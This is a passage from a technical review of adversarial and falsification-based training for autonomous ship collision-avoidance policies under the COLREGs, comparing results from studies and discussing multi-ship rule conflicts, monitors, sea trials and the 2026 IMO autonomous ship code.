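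A test can also be unfair when every other ship obeys the rules. Pedersen and colleagues simulate a three-ship conflict in which a ship must turn to starboard for a vessel ahead but hold its course for one crossing from port. A starboard turn takes it farther from the first vessel but close behind the second. Making a full circle before the starboard turn takes it farther from the second vessel but closer to the first. A falsification program could produce many such violations without revealing a fault in the controller, so Müller and colleagues restrict their search to two ships. With more ships, a tester would first have to check that at least one maneuver satisfies all the rules.

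## Training on the violations found

A scenario in which a controller breaks a rule can also be used for training. Müller and colleagues point out that it is hard to adapt a conventional planner directly to a counterexample, but an RL policy can be trained on it. During training, their algorithm searches for scenarios in which the policy breaks a rule, adds them to the training scenarios, and repeats the search with the improved policy.

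### Earlier methods for robots and cars

*Adversarial training* pits a policy against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated driving, writes the goal as

```
max over π  ( min over f  J(π, f) )
```

where π is the policy, f is the environment (including other traffic) and J is the expected total reward. The inner part finds the environment in which the policy does worst, and the outer part improves the policy there. In practice, algorithms alternate between the two.

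In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks this way. One controlled a simulated robot, such as a two-legged walker, and the other pushed the robot's feet or torso to make it fail. The networks took turns training, each against a fixed version of the other. The best walker trained with an opponent earned a reward of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained without. On three of the five tasks, the best policies from the two methods did about equally well. The benefit was clearer when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground after training.

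Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong opponent can always prevent success. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports several experiments in which both safety and efficiency were poor, probably because the opponent had become too strong for the vehicle's controller to recover. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, add that an opponent whose reward is the exact opposite of the policy's can make the policy overly conservative. They changed the opponent's objective so that the opponent produces difficult but solvable situations.

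#### Replacing the opponent with a search

A learned opponent needs its own reward, and traffic rules are hard to express as rewards. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) replaced the opponent with a falsification program that takes the rule as a temporal-logic formula. They trained two car-following controllers, a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control. The formula required the car never to collide or reverse.

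The policies first trained for 200,000 steps without interference, because starting it too early slowed their learning. After that, the program searched for ten ways the car in front could cause a violation after every ten rounds of training, and the policies continued training on them. The car in front always started at least a safe distance ahead, so a collision was avoidable.

The researchers trained ten policies per method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios based on recorded German highway traffic and on as many random ones. The collision rates were:

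| Training | Braking assistant, recorded | Braking assistant, random | Cruise control, recorded | Cruise control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Learned opponent | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues explain that a learned opponent searches for situations in which the policy earns little reward, but these may not be dangerous. The falsification program keeps searching until it finds dangerous situations.

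The braking assistant's reward penalized only collisions and reversing, not braking too early, so its result does not measure efficiency. The cruise control was also penalized for driving more slowly than the car ahead, and the policies trained with falsification still earned slightly more reward than the others. Safer driving therefore did not visibly reduce efficiency in this task, but following one car in a straight lane is much simpler than steering around a ship and back toward a destination.

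#### Correcting a finished policy

*Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) starts from an already trained policy. The program finds failures and identifies the first state in each where the policy's action breaks the requirement. It trains a second policy starting just before those states, then shifts the original policy toward the second one's actions on the corrected trajectories. The original policy should change little elsewhere.

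They compared this correction with three policies trained from scratch. All three received a penalty for violations, but they trained on different scenarios. The table gives the number of failures found in each policy:

| Task | Ordinary scenarios | Failures only | Both | Targeted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 in the paper's table, none according to its text |
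| Two-legged walking | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Training only on failures made the walker much worse. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain that the retrained policy lost the original policy's optimized behavior and so failed in new ways. Policies trained on both kinds of scenario did at least as well as those trained on either kind alone.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the tests varied conditions, such as the length of the pole, that had not varied when the policy was trained on ordinary scenarios. Varying them randomly during training might have removed some of its failures without any search. The method is also unsuitable for the give-way rules, because it cannot handle requirements with temporal operators. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey later extended the method to several agents in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent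 Reinforcement Learning*.

### The algorithm for ships

Müller and colleagues keep the overall scheme of Wang and colleagues but use the more complicated give-way rules. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It draws 16 random starts. The ego vessel begins 4 to 6 km south of the center of the area and heads roughly north at 7.5 meters per second. Its destination is 4 to 6 km north of the center. The adversary vessel starts where a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter can easily develop.
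2. For each start, it searches for accelerations and turning commands with which the adversary vessel makes the current policy break a rule. A search ends when it finds a violation or has run 320 simulations.
3. It stores each start and the corresponding commands in a pool of 1,024 scenarios. When the pool is full, each new scenario replaces the oldest.
4. It trains the policy with PPO on scenarios drawn from the pool. The next searches target the updated policy.

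Because its score includes a large constant, the search ranks every scenario with an encounter ahead of every scenario without one. If the constant is 1,000, a scenario that misses triggering a rule by 40 seconds scores 1,040, and one that misses by 5 seconds scores 1,005. If a rule applies and the ego vessel complies with a margin of 12 seconds, the score is 12. If the ego vessel turns 12 degrees instead of 20, the score is at most −9 and the search has succeeded.

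The score measures compliance with the rule, not the ego vessel's reward, so merely keeping the ego vessel from its destination does not help the search. The adversary vessel must also obey its own rules. These choices exclude many unfair scenarios, but the algorithm does not check whether the ego vessel could have complied. The missing check may matter, since *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a study of simulated driving, found that policies performed better after training on solvable adversarial scenarios than on unrestricted ones.

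Stored scenarios can also become outdated. The pool contains the adversary vessel's commands, which the search selected to exploit one version of the policy. If a later version turns a minute earlier, the same commands may not even produce an encounter. With 16 new scenarios per round, a scenario stays in the full pool for 64 rounds, so the policy trains on scenarios found against many earlier versions as well as the current one.

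This helps because a policy trained only on its latest failures might forget how to handle older ones. It is less clear how much the repeated searching contributes. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* argues that fresh scenarios prevent a policy from overfitting to a fixed set. But *Adv-BMT* (2025), another driving study, found only a slight improvement when the generated collisions adapted to the current policy instead of coming from a fixed set.

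### The experiment

Müller and colleagues compared falsification, using CMA-ES, PSO or simulated annealing, with a tuned baseline that trained on random encounters. The baseline used a new scenario in every episode, and the adversary vessel's commands fluctuated randomly around zero. The researchers trained ten policies with each of the four methods, for 20 million steps per policy.

They tested the policies on two sets of 10,000 scenarios. The random tests came from the same distribution as the baseline's training scenarios, and the falsifying tests came from the scenarios that the searches had generated during training. The three search methods gave similar results, so the table shows their range:

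| Result | Baseline, random tests | Falsification, random tests | Baseline, falsifying tests | Falsification, falsifying tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% | 30.6% | 26.3–27.4% |
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Broke a rule, share of all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% | 42.4% | 13.2–13.3% |

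Müller and colleagues conclude that falsification provides more relevant training scenarios and leads to more consistent compliance. They support this with two statistical tests across the ten policies per method. Training scenarios from the falsification runs came significantly closer to triggering a rule, or triggered it more clearly, than random ones. The policies trained with falsification also had significantly larger average margins when a rule applied in the random tests, at 15.2 to 16.8 seconds compared with 10.9.

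The first version of the study, from 2025, trained five policies per method and reported each encounter type separately. Compliance rose from 93 to 96 percent in crossings, from 96 to 98 percent in head-on encounters and from 78 to 94 percent in overtaking. The baseline's overtaking compliance had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across its five policies, so one or two bad training runs may explain much of that gain. The later experiment is stronger evidence because it used more policies and gave the baseline new scenarios throughout training instead of a fixed set of 10,000.

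### More encounters, about as many violations

On the random tests, compliance when a rule applied rose by 11 to 12 percentage points, but the number of violations hardly changed. The baseline had an encounter that triggered a rule in 21 of every 100 voyages and broke a rule in 4.3. The policies trained with CMA-ES had one in about 38 and broke a rule in 3.7.

The compliance rates therefore cover different encounters. Suppose a CMA-ES policy handled the baseline's 21 encounters exactly as the baseline did, with 4.3 violations, and also handled 17 easy encounters correctly. Its compliance rate would be 89 percent, almost the same as the reported 90 percent, although it did no better than the baseline in the encounters they shared. The comparison of average margins has the same problem.

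This is an extreme case, and the additional encounters may not have been easy. If they were as difficult as those the baseline faced, the policies trained with falsification did maneuver much better. A direct test would place every policy in the same situations at the moment a rule begins to apply and compare what they do next.

The reduction in violations per voyage is also uncertain. It is 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, while the rate varied by about 1 point between policies trained with the same method. The reduction is about 1.3 times its standard error for CMA-ES and about 2 times for PSO, so chance alone could plausibly produce differences of this size.

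In the 2025 version, the reward included a bonus for every encounter handled correctly, which could have led the policies to get into more of them. The later version has only a penalty for violations, yet its policies also got into more encounters. One possible reason is that policies trained mostly on forced encounters had little chance to learn how to prevent them. Another is that a ship that takes longer to arrive spends more time near the other ship.

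### What the falsifying tests measure

The improvement was much larger on the falsifying tests. In 100 of these scenarios, the baseline broke a rule in about 42 and the policies trained with CMA-ES in about 13. Of the 29 violations avoided, about 13 correspond to additional encounters that the policies handled correctly, and about 16 to additional voyages in which no rule applied. The gain therefore came from both better maneuvers and fewer encounters, whereas encounters increased on the random tests.

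This is the best evidence that the policies learned something useful about difficult encounters. But the test scenarios came from the falsification runs, so these policies had trained on similar scenarios and the baseline had not. Compliance also varied with the kind of scenario, so neither test alone shows which policy's violations are harder to find.

The choice of scenarios also has an effect in the opposite direction, because the searches selected them to make versions of the policies trained with falsification fail, not the baseline. But many of those versions came from early in training, when the policies steered badly, so the scenarios that made them fail may be easy for the finished policies.

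Pinto and colleagues used a fairer test, in which they froze each finished policy and trained a new opponent against it. The equivalent for ships would be to run new searches against every finished policy, with the same starts and number of simulations. If the searches found violations for 80 percent of the starts against the baseline and 30 percent against another policy, the second policy would clearly be harder to break. Testers should also use a search method that was not part of training, because a policy might learn to handle the particular scenarios that CMA-ES tends to find.

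### The cost in arrivals

Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the destination. In their example voyages, the policy trained with falsification makes larger evasive maneuvers than the baseline, particularly in crossing and overtaking. These maneuvers take time, and an episode ends after 20 minutes. At its starting speed of 7.5 meters per second, a ship would cover only 9 km in that time, while the destination is about 10 km from the start on average.

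A ship that averages 10 meters per second, the highest speed without a penalty, can cover 12 km in the time allowed. It has about 2.3 km to spare on an average voyage, since it only needs to come within 300 meters of the destination. A 56-degree turn held for four minutes would use about 1.5 km of this. At 8.5 meters per second, the ship has only 500 meters to spare, so a proper maneuver could easily make it late. In some of the missed arrivals, the ship may therefore have given way correctly and run out of time.

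But giving way cannot explain the whole loss. The CMA-ES policies had no encounter that triggered a rule in 62 of 100 random tests, yet they arrived in only 46, so they must have failed to arrive in at least 17 voyages in which they never had to give way. The minimum is 19 and 23 for the other two search methods, and 4 for the baseline.

In some of these voyages, the ship may have turned away so early that no rule applied. That could be prudent seamanship or the excessive caution that Huang and colleagues describe. Alternatively, the policies may have become worse at ordinary navigation because they had too little practice at it, like the walker that trained only on failures. The published result tables do not distinguish late arrivals from voyages that ended with overlapping protected circles, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

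Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the traffic. On the random tests, the baseline reached its destination without breaking a rule in at least 70.8 percent of voyages, even if every violation occurred on a voyage that arrived. The policies trained with falsification did so in at most 46.7 percent. Compared with the baseline, their share of voyages with a violation was less than one percentage point lower, while their share of arrivals was about 30 points lower. The trade-off is much more favorable in difficult traffic, where their share of voyages with a violation was 29 points lower and their share of arrivals was 3 to 4 points lower.

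A designer may reasonably accept late arrivals to prevent violations, since a delay is usually much less serious than a collision. But other methods, such as raising the penalty for violations, can do the same. Falsification is worth the added complexity only if it prevents more violations than those methods do for the same loss of arrivals. Krasowski and Althoff's verified agent broke no formalized rule and arrived only about 4 percentage points less often than its unrestricted counterpart, although its task was different.

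Mixing in ordinary scenarios might reduce the loss. *Adv-BMT* paired every recorded traffic scene with one generated collision scene, so half of the training scenarios remained ordinary. Training for a ship policy could similarly take half of its episodes from the pool and half from random traffic.

### The cost in simulation

All four methods trained each policy for 20 million steps, but this total excludes the simulations used in the searches. Each round runs up to 16 searches of 320 simulations, and each simulation lasts up to 80 steps, for a maximum of 409,600 steps per round. Replacing the whole pool once takes 64 rounds, which could use up to 26 million steps, more than the 20 million counted for training one policy.

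The actual number is lower because searches stop when they find a violation and some voyages end early. A search step also takes less computation than a training step because the program runs the policy without updating it, and a computer can simulate many candidates in parallel. Still, training with falsification may have used far more simulation than training the baseline, so equal training steps do not mean equal computation.

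Müller and colleagues argue that falsification will nevertheless become more efficient when the goal is very high compliance. Each search takes roughly the same amount of computation, while violations in random simulation become rarer as the policy improves. At the baseline's violation rate of 4.3 percent, random simulation finds a violation about once in 23 voyages. At a rate of 0.01 percent, it would need 10,000 voyages on average. A search limited to 320 simulations would then need fewer simulations per violation found, as long as it succeeded more than about 3 percent of the time.

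The argument is sound for such rare failures, but failures of the policies in this experiment were not yet that rare. Against the baseline, a search would have to use fewer than 23 simulations per violation to beat random sampling. Against the policies trained with falsification, the threshold is 27 to 29. A limit of 320 keeps the number of simulations per search constant, but the number per violation still rises if more searches fail as the policy improves.

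#### Why rare events slow down learning

For support, Müller and colleagues cite a theorem from Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). A learning algorithm uses a batch of examples to estimate how to change a neural network. If only a few of the examples contain useful information, the estimate varies greatly from one batch to the next.

Suppose a share p of the examples is safety-critical and the ordinary examples contribute nothing to the estimate on average. The algorithm can then replace their contributions with zero without biasing the result. Liu and Feng prove that this never increases the variance. If the squared contributions are also unrelated to whether an example is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/p, which is about 5 if 21 percent of voyages are informative and about 23 if 4.3 percent are.

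Ship training does not fit the main condition well. On a voyage without an encounter, the policy still learns to steer toward its destination, keep a sensible speed and arrive on time, so ignoring such voyages removes part of the task. Liu and Feng allow the condition to hold only approximately, but their example is a program that learns to make other cars behave dangerously, and ordinary driving usually contains no useful information for that program.

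The theorem's calculation also weights critical events by their natural frequency. Falsification makes these events common without reducing their weight to compensate, so the policy learns to perform well in a different mixture of traffic. A designer may want this, but it changes the objective as well as speeding up learning. The lower arrival rate on random tests is consistent with such a change. Because the theorem concerns the variance of an estimate, it does not account for the computation needed to find the critical examples.

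### Separating adversarial search from more practice

A policy trained with falsification differs from the baseline in two main ways. It has more encounters during training, and an algorithm chooses those encounters to exploit its weaknesses. The falsifying tests triggered a rule for the baseline in 66 percent of scenarios, about three times as often as the random tests, so more practice alone might explain much of the improvement.

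The most informative control would be to run the same search but stop as soon as a rule applies, without trying to make the policy break that rule. The policy would then train on many encounters that no algorithm had selected for difficulty. If it complied about as often as the policies trained with full falsification, the adversarial part of the search would be unnecessary. A designer could then produce the encounters with less computation by starting the ships just before a collision risk arises.

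Another control would still search for violations, but try up to 320 random sets of commands for the adversary vessel instead of using CMA-ES. CMA-ES, PSO and simulated annealing produced almost the same compliance, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters little here. Random search also did surprisingly well on some requirements in the 2026 falsification competition. If it worked equally well for training ships, guiding the search by robustness would add little at this level of difficulty.

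The baseline could also learn more from its own violations. Its 20 million training steps contain at least 250,000 episodes. Even at its final violation rate of 4.3 percent, more than 10,000 of these would contain a violation, enough to fill the pool ten times. A program could store these scenarios and replay them more often without additional searches. A separate baseline should receive as many extra training steps as the falsification runs use for searching, or the same amount of extra computing time, since a training step takes more computation than a search step.

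Finally, the researchers could train each method with several different penalties for breaking a rule and plot the violation rate against the arrival rate. The baseline arrives more often, while the policies trained with falsification comply more often when a rule applies, so it is unclear which would comply more often if both arrived equally often. If falsification produced fewer violations at the same arrival rate, it would do more than make the policies more cautious.

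## From two simulated ships to real traffic

Krasowski and Althoff, like Müller and colleagues, trained and tested their controllers in a simulator with one other ship. At sea there may be several other ships, whose crews react in ways nobody can predict exactly.

### A third ship

Suppose the northbound and westbound ships are seven minutes from a collision, both moving at 7.5 meters per second. A third ship is 3.15 km behind the northbound one, on the same course, moving at 15 meters per second. If none of them maneuvers, all three reach the same point at the same time.

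The northbound ship must give way to the westbound one. Under Müller and colleagues' time limits, it must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 135 seconds. But the third ship is overtaking it, so the northbound ship is also a stand-on vessel. Under the 2021 stand-on formula, it must stay within 10 degrees of its present heading for as long as the overtaking ship poses a collision risk.

The northbound ship can hold its course first and turn afterward only if the overtaking ship ends the risk within 123 seconds. By then the northbound ship has to exceed 10 degrees, because it needs about 12 seconds at its top turning rate to get from 10 to 20 degrees. But the overtaking ship has 210 seconds to end the risk, and if it takes that long, every maneuver by the northbound ship breaks a rule. Slowing down doesn't help, because only a turn satisfies the crossing formula and the law also requires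 a stand-on vessel to keep its speed.

Action masking fails in this situation if the program checks each pair of ships separately. The crossing rule would permit only starboard turns, and the stand-on rule would permit only holding course and speed. No action satisfies both rules, so the mask would set every probability to zero and leave nothing to scale up. Krasowski and Althoff rank give-way rules above the stand-on rule, which would resolve this case in favor of the turn. Their ranking would not resolve a conflict between two give-way duties, such as when a crossing requires a starboard turn while the ship is overtaking another vessel close on its starboard side.

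*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different fallback. Its planner, which involves no learning, selects the velocity closest to the desired one that satisfies a constraint for each nearby ship. If no such velocity exists, it commands the ship to stop. In the example, stopping would keep the northbound ship out of the westbound ship's way, but the overtaking ship would reach it in three and a half minutes instead of seven. The paper's test with two other ships was easier because one came head-on and the other from starboard, and both encounters call for a starboard turn. The ship stayed at least 597 meters from the others.

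Falsification has trouble for the same reason. If the northbound ship turns 15 degrees, it falls 5 degrees short of one requirement and exceeds the limit set by the other by 5 degrees. The robustness of this turn, converted to seconds, is −5.8. No other turn scores better while the conflict lasts, so the violation isn't evidence of a fault in the controller. A policy trained on such scenarios would be penalized whatever it did, so it could learn to avoid traffic but not to handle the conflict.

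### Ranking the rules only partially

A program could settle such conflicts by ranking all the duties, but the COLREGs provide only a partial ranking. They put avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the encounter rules. They do not specify whether a ship should break its give-way duty or its stand-on duty when it cannot fulfill both.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* keeps this gap in the ranking. A *posetal game* is a mathematical model in which several players' choices affect one another and each player ranks its objectives only partially. Here the players are ships, and each chooses a complete trajectory.

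The method gives each ship three scores for every other ship: one for avoiding a collision, one for giving way and one for standing on. The last two are the robustness of the pairwise formulas, capped at zero so that a ship gains nothing by exceeding a requirement. Collision scores rank above give-way and stand-on scores, which are *incomparable*, meaning neither outranks the other. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every score on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one.

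In the three-ship example, suppose the northbound ship can either hold its course or turn 60 degrees. If holding course leads to a collision and turning does not, turning is better. If neither leads to a collision, both are acceptable, because each breaks one rule and keeps the other. The ordering also allows the 15-degree turn, because it breaks both rules by a smaller amount. An experienced master would probably reject that turn, because other crews might not notice it.

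The solution of the game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of trajectories in which no ship could do better by changing only its own. A shipowner may add private objectives, such as a short route, with lower priority than the legal ones, or settle a priority that the law leaves open. The researchers prove that such additions can remove equilibria but not create new ones, so every remaining solution is legal. In one three-ship encounter, the legal rules alone allowed 102 equilibria, and adding an objective for each ship to reach its destination quickly reduced this to 17.

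The ships still have to agree on one equilibrium without revealing their private objectives. In one protocol, each ship broadcasts every equilibrium it would accept, and they all adopt whichever equilibrium common to all the lists has the best public score. This took between 22 and 271 messages in the tests. In another protocol, the ships pass a joint plan around, and each changes its own part until no ship makes further changes. This took only 11 to 18 messages on average, but it often led to a worse solution unless the ships repeated it from several starting plans.

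The researchers tested the method in seven simulated encounters:

| Encounter | Ships | Rules broken in the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing with a fishing vessel | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle, in which each ship gives way to one and stands on for the other | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle with a fishing vessel | 3 | 1 |
| Crossing and overtaking together | 3 | 2 |
| Encounter with a fishing and a sailing vessel | 4 | 5 |
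| "Gauntlet" of power-driven ships | 4 | 2 |

No ships collided. In the combined crossing and overtaking encounter, which has the same structure as the example above, the ships fulfilled every give-way duty but broke two stand-on duties.

An audit then classified all 13 violations as forced, meaning that the ship could not have reduced the violation without doing worse on a score of higher or incomparable priority. This follows from the definition of an equilibrium, since a ship that could have done so would have. The audit therefore confirms that the program works as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the maneuvers were good seamanship.

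The audit is more useful for finding ships that ignore the rules. In four further tests, one ship headed straight for its destination at full speed while the others responded legally. The audit identified that ship in three of the tests. In the fourth, it was the stand-on vessel relative to both other ships, so its straight course was legal.

The same ordering could repair both masking and falsification. Any finite set of trajectories contains at least one that no other beats, so a mask that allowed only unbeaten trajectories would never rule out every option. A falsification program could count a violation against the controller only if a legally better trajectory was available. However, the tests involved no learned policy, and each ship chose its whole trajectory before the encounter began. The tested program also compared every combination of trajectories, up to 164,934 for four ships,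 and this number grows exponentially as ships are added. A crewed ship without the software could not take part in the exchange of plans.

### Traffic that reacts

Simulated ships usually follow a fixed track or, in falsification, commands from a search algorithm. Ships controlled by the Intelligent Sailing Model of Krasowski and colleagues instead react to traffic according to the COLREGs, much as cars in road simulators react to traffic using standard driver models.

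The model has two layers. The upper layer checks the encounter predicates and, if an encounter lasts, replaces the ship's route with temporary waypoints. In a crossing, the give-way vessel first turns at least 45 degrees to starboard, or more if the other ship's current position lies farther to the right. It then sails at right angles to its old course until the other ship is two ship lengths behind it, runs parallel to its old course for a while and then returns to its route. The lower layer calculates the accelerations and turning rates needed to follow the waypoints, so a user can simulate a different type of ship by changing the ship's physical limits.

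The researchers ran the model in 4,049 scenarios, including the 2,000 constructed encounters and 49 recorded ones that Krasowski and Althoff used for their learning agents:

| Other ship | Scenarios | Collisions, container ship | Collisions, tanker | Reached destination, container ship | Reached destination, tanker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also follows the model | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 98.3% |
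| Constructed track, no reaction | 2,000 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Track from AIS data | 49 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

In every collision, the ship that followed the model was the stand-on vessel. The model has no emergency maneuver, so the ship held its course when the other ship failed to give way. Tests with unresponsive ships therefore mostly measure how a controller copes with ships that break the rules. That is worth testing, but the results can be misleading about how the controller would perform among competent crews.

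Ships that both follow the model do not collide in the simulations, which shows that its rules work together. Whether real crews steer this way remains untested, because the evaluation used nearly the same predicates used to steer the ships and did not compare their tracks with those of human crews. A policy trained only among such ships might learn to rely on a standard 45-degree turn that a real officer would not make.

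In a demonstration with six ships, the model needed about a third of a second of computing time per simulated second. Each ship dealt with the conflict it detected first. That worked in the demonstration, where the ships met in three separate pairs. In the example with the overtaking ship, a program that detected the overtaking first would hold its course and not respond to the westbound ship until the overtaking was over.

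### When the other ship's future is uncertain

A controller at sea also has to work with imperfect measurements. Patil and colleagues allow for this by enlarging the velocity obstacle. If the other ship's position could be wrong by 100 meters, they add 100 meters to the radius of the circle around it. For two ships 4.2 km apart whose circles have radii that add up to 1.8 km, this would move each edge of the cone from 25 to about 27 degrees from its center line. They widen the obstacle further to allow for errors in the other ship's velocity.

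This covers errors in current sensor measurements, but not what the other ship will do next. *Staying on Spec* describes a monitor that calculates robustness over a region of possible future states. It returns an interval from the lowest to the highest robustness in that region, rather than a single number.

Suppose the westbound ship is 4.5 km away and most likely moving at 7.5 meters per second, but its speed could be anything from 7 to 8. A collision is less than 420 seconds away only if the ships close at more than 10.7 meters per second. At the most likely speed they close at 10.6, so a monitor that uses a single prediction detects no collision risk, with a margin of −0.9 seconds. Over the whole range of speeds, the margin runs from −3.8 to +2.1 seconds. The new monitor would already start an evasive maneuver, because it does so as soon as the upper end of the range is positive.

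The researchers built the regions in three steps:

1. They sent a model ship across a laboratory pool about 100 times with random commands and measured how far its motion departed from a standard ship model. The largest departures set the limits for disturbances such as waves.
2. They simulated 1,500 short voyages with random disturbances within these limits and fitted a region around the results for each moment of the next 2.5 seconds.
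3. They checked the regions against another 1,500 simulated voyages. Statistically, it is almost certain that the regions contain at least 95.5 percent of complete voyages, as long as the real ship behaves like the simulated one.

A one-meter model tugboat then met a 2.6-meter model drillship in the pool, in head-on and crossing encounters, half of them in waves. Each of three monitors decided when the tugboat should turn. One used the new intervals, one used ordinary STL with a single predicted path, and one used the time to the closest point of approach, a common measure in the maritime literature. Adding up the published rates gives these totals:

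| Monitor | Encounters | Missed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness intervals | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary STL | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to closest approach | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The advantage over ordinary STL is fairly convincing, though the difference between five collisions and none is of borderline statistical significance. The simpler measure differed by only one collision, which could easily be chance. It also triggered earlier on average in three of the four settings, although the researchers found its timing inconsistent. Having no collisions in 40 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7 percent.

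The researchers set up every trial to produce an encounter, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because a monitor that acts on the upper end of an interval will sometimes trigger an unnecessary turn, which breaks a rule if the ship is the stand-on vessel. The monitor also checks only whether a duty to give way has arisen, not whether the ship then fulfills it. Its predictions cover 2.5 seconds and use positions from a motion-capture system. A full-size ship needs predictions minutes ahead, and the region of possible positions would grow much larger in that time.

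### Learned steering on real vessels

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation and then used it to steer a 17-ton unmanned vessel in open water. To their knowledge, this was the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel this size. The policy, trained with PPO, chooses one of 18 headings at each step. Its inputs are a map-like image of the vessel's surroundings and a short history of observations, from which it can infer how currents and momentum affect the vessel's motion. The researchers randomly varied the current, sensor readings and commands during training so that the policy would not depend on the simulator's exact behavior.

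A mask removes headings that would soon lead to a collision with another ship or the coast. Neither the mask nor the reward contains collision rules, whereas the mask of Krasowski and Althoff does. The paper gives the example of a mask that looks five control steps ahead. On the real vessel, which received one command per second at 10 knots, that would be five seconds, or about 26 meters. Such a mask can prevent an imminent collision, but a ship has to look minutes ahead to give way early.

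In simulation, the policy reached its destination in 93 percent of runs along a coast and 90 percent of runs into a port. A policy with a reward for obeying the COLREGs reached it in 83 and 77 percent. The percentages are consistent with only 30 runs per scenario, in which case the gap along the coast would be about three runs. The moving obstacles followed fixed routes and did not react.

For the sea trials, the researchers placed virtual coastlines and virtual fixed obstacles on open water and added real ships from AIS broadcasts. An operator on board could take over at any time. The published tracks of the full policy are smooth and free of collisions. A version trained without random variation swung from side to side, and one without memory of past observations steered erratically and collided. These comparisons suggest that random variation in training and memory both help a policy transfer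 to a real vessel. But the paper shows individual tracks instead of success rates, and the trials did not test whether the vessel gave way to real ships as the COLREGs require.

In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) did put collision rules on real boats, but the boats did not learn them. Teams of four or eight small robotic boats searched a 100-by-60-meter area of a river for imaginary swimmers. *Coevolution* produced the search behavior. A program maintained 50 neural networks for each boat, tested them in teams in simulation, kept the successful ones and altered them at random. It credited each boat with the rescues that the team would have missed without that boat.

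A separate, handwritten behavior scored each possible heading and speed by how well it complied with the COLREGs, and another kept the boats inside the area. Each boat chose the action with the highest weighted sum of scores. A safety filter based on control barrier functions could override that choice to keep the boats at least 13 meters apart. The filter assumed the worst case, in which the other boats would turn hard toward the boat at full speed.

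The researchers did 14 runs, half with the evolved search behavior and half with a handwritten one. They report no collisions, but the boats did not always keep the 13 meters between them. The boats passed within 8 meters of each other 51 times, including 11 times at less than 4 meters. The filter used a simplified model of the boats' motion, and the river's current could push the boats together. As with the F-16, a guarantee that holds in the model did not hold exactly on the real vehicle.

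In four of the runs, a person steered an extra boat that deliberately broke the COLREGs and got in the way. These runs had 16 passes at 4 to 8 meters, compared with 4 in the matching runs without the extra boat, though adding any boat to a small area would cause some increase. The team's training had not included a boat that deliberately broke the rules.

The weighted sum also predictably let boats leave the permitted area. In every run with eight boats, two to four of them left, because the behavior that steered them toward swimmers could outweigh the behavior that kept them inside. A weighted collision rule can be outweighed in the same way. If the rules are ranked instead, no number of rescued swimmers can justify a lower score on a higher-ranked rule. Ranking is safer for merchant ships but may be wrong for a rescue boat.

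### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted the first worldwide safety code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. According to the adopting resolution, existing IMO rules do not fully cover the safe operation of these ships, particularly alongside conventional ones. IMO invites governments to apply the code from 1 July 2026, but it is not binding. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) says the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, which are far larger than the vessels in the trials above.

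The code supplements SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. It is *goal-based*, meaning that it describes the result a ship must achieve and leaves the technical means to the designer. According to Baird Maritime's *IMO lays new safety code for autonomous ships*, the goal is to maintain the required level of safety when a ship's key functions run remotely or autonomously. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships*, which relied on a February draft, found few detailed requirements like those in SOLAS for equipment such as lifeboats. Autonomous ships must also comply with the COLREGs.

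IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives the timetable for a binding version of the voluntary code. In December 2026, a working group is due to start planning an "experience-building phase" with the voluntary code. Work on the binding code follows in 2028, drawing on the results of that phase. IMO expects to adopt the binding code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

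Under a goal-based code, a developer needs to convince an authority that its design achieves the goal. For navigation software, "complies with the COLREGs" is too vague to test, and formal specifications can turn it into a criterion that both can check. The authority would first have to accept the formulas and their time limits, since a maneuver can fail with a 60-second limit and pass with a 70-second one. It would also need a way to judge encounters with several ships, where even the best maneuver may break a pairwise rule.

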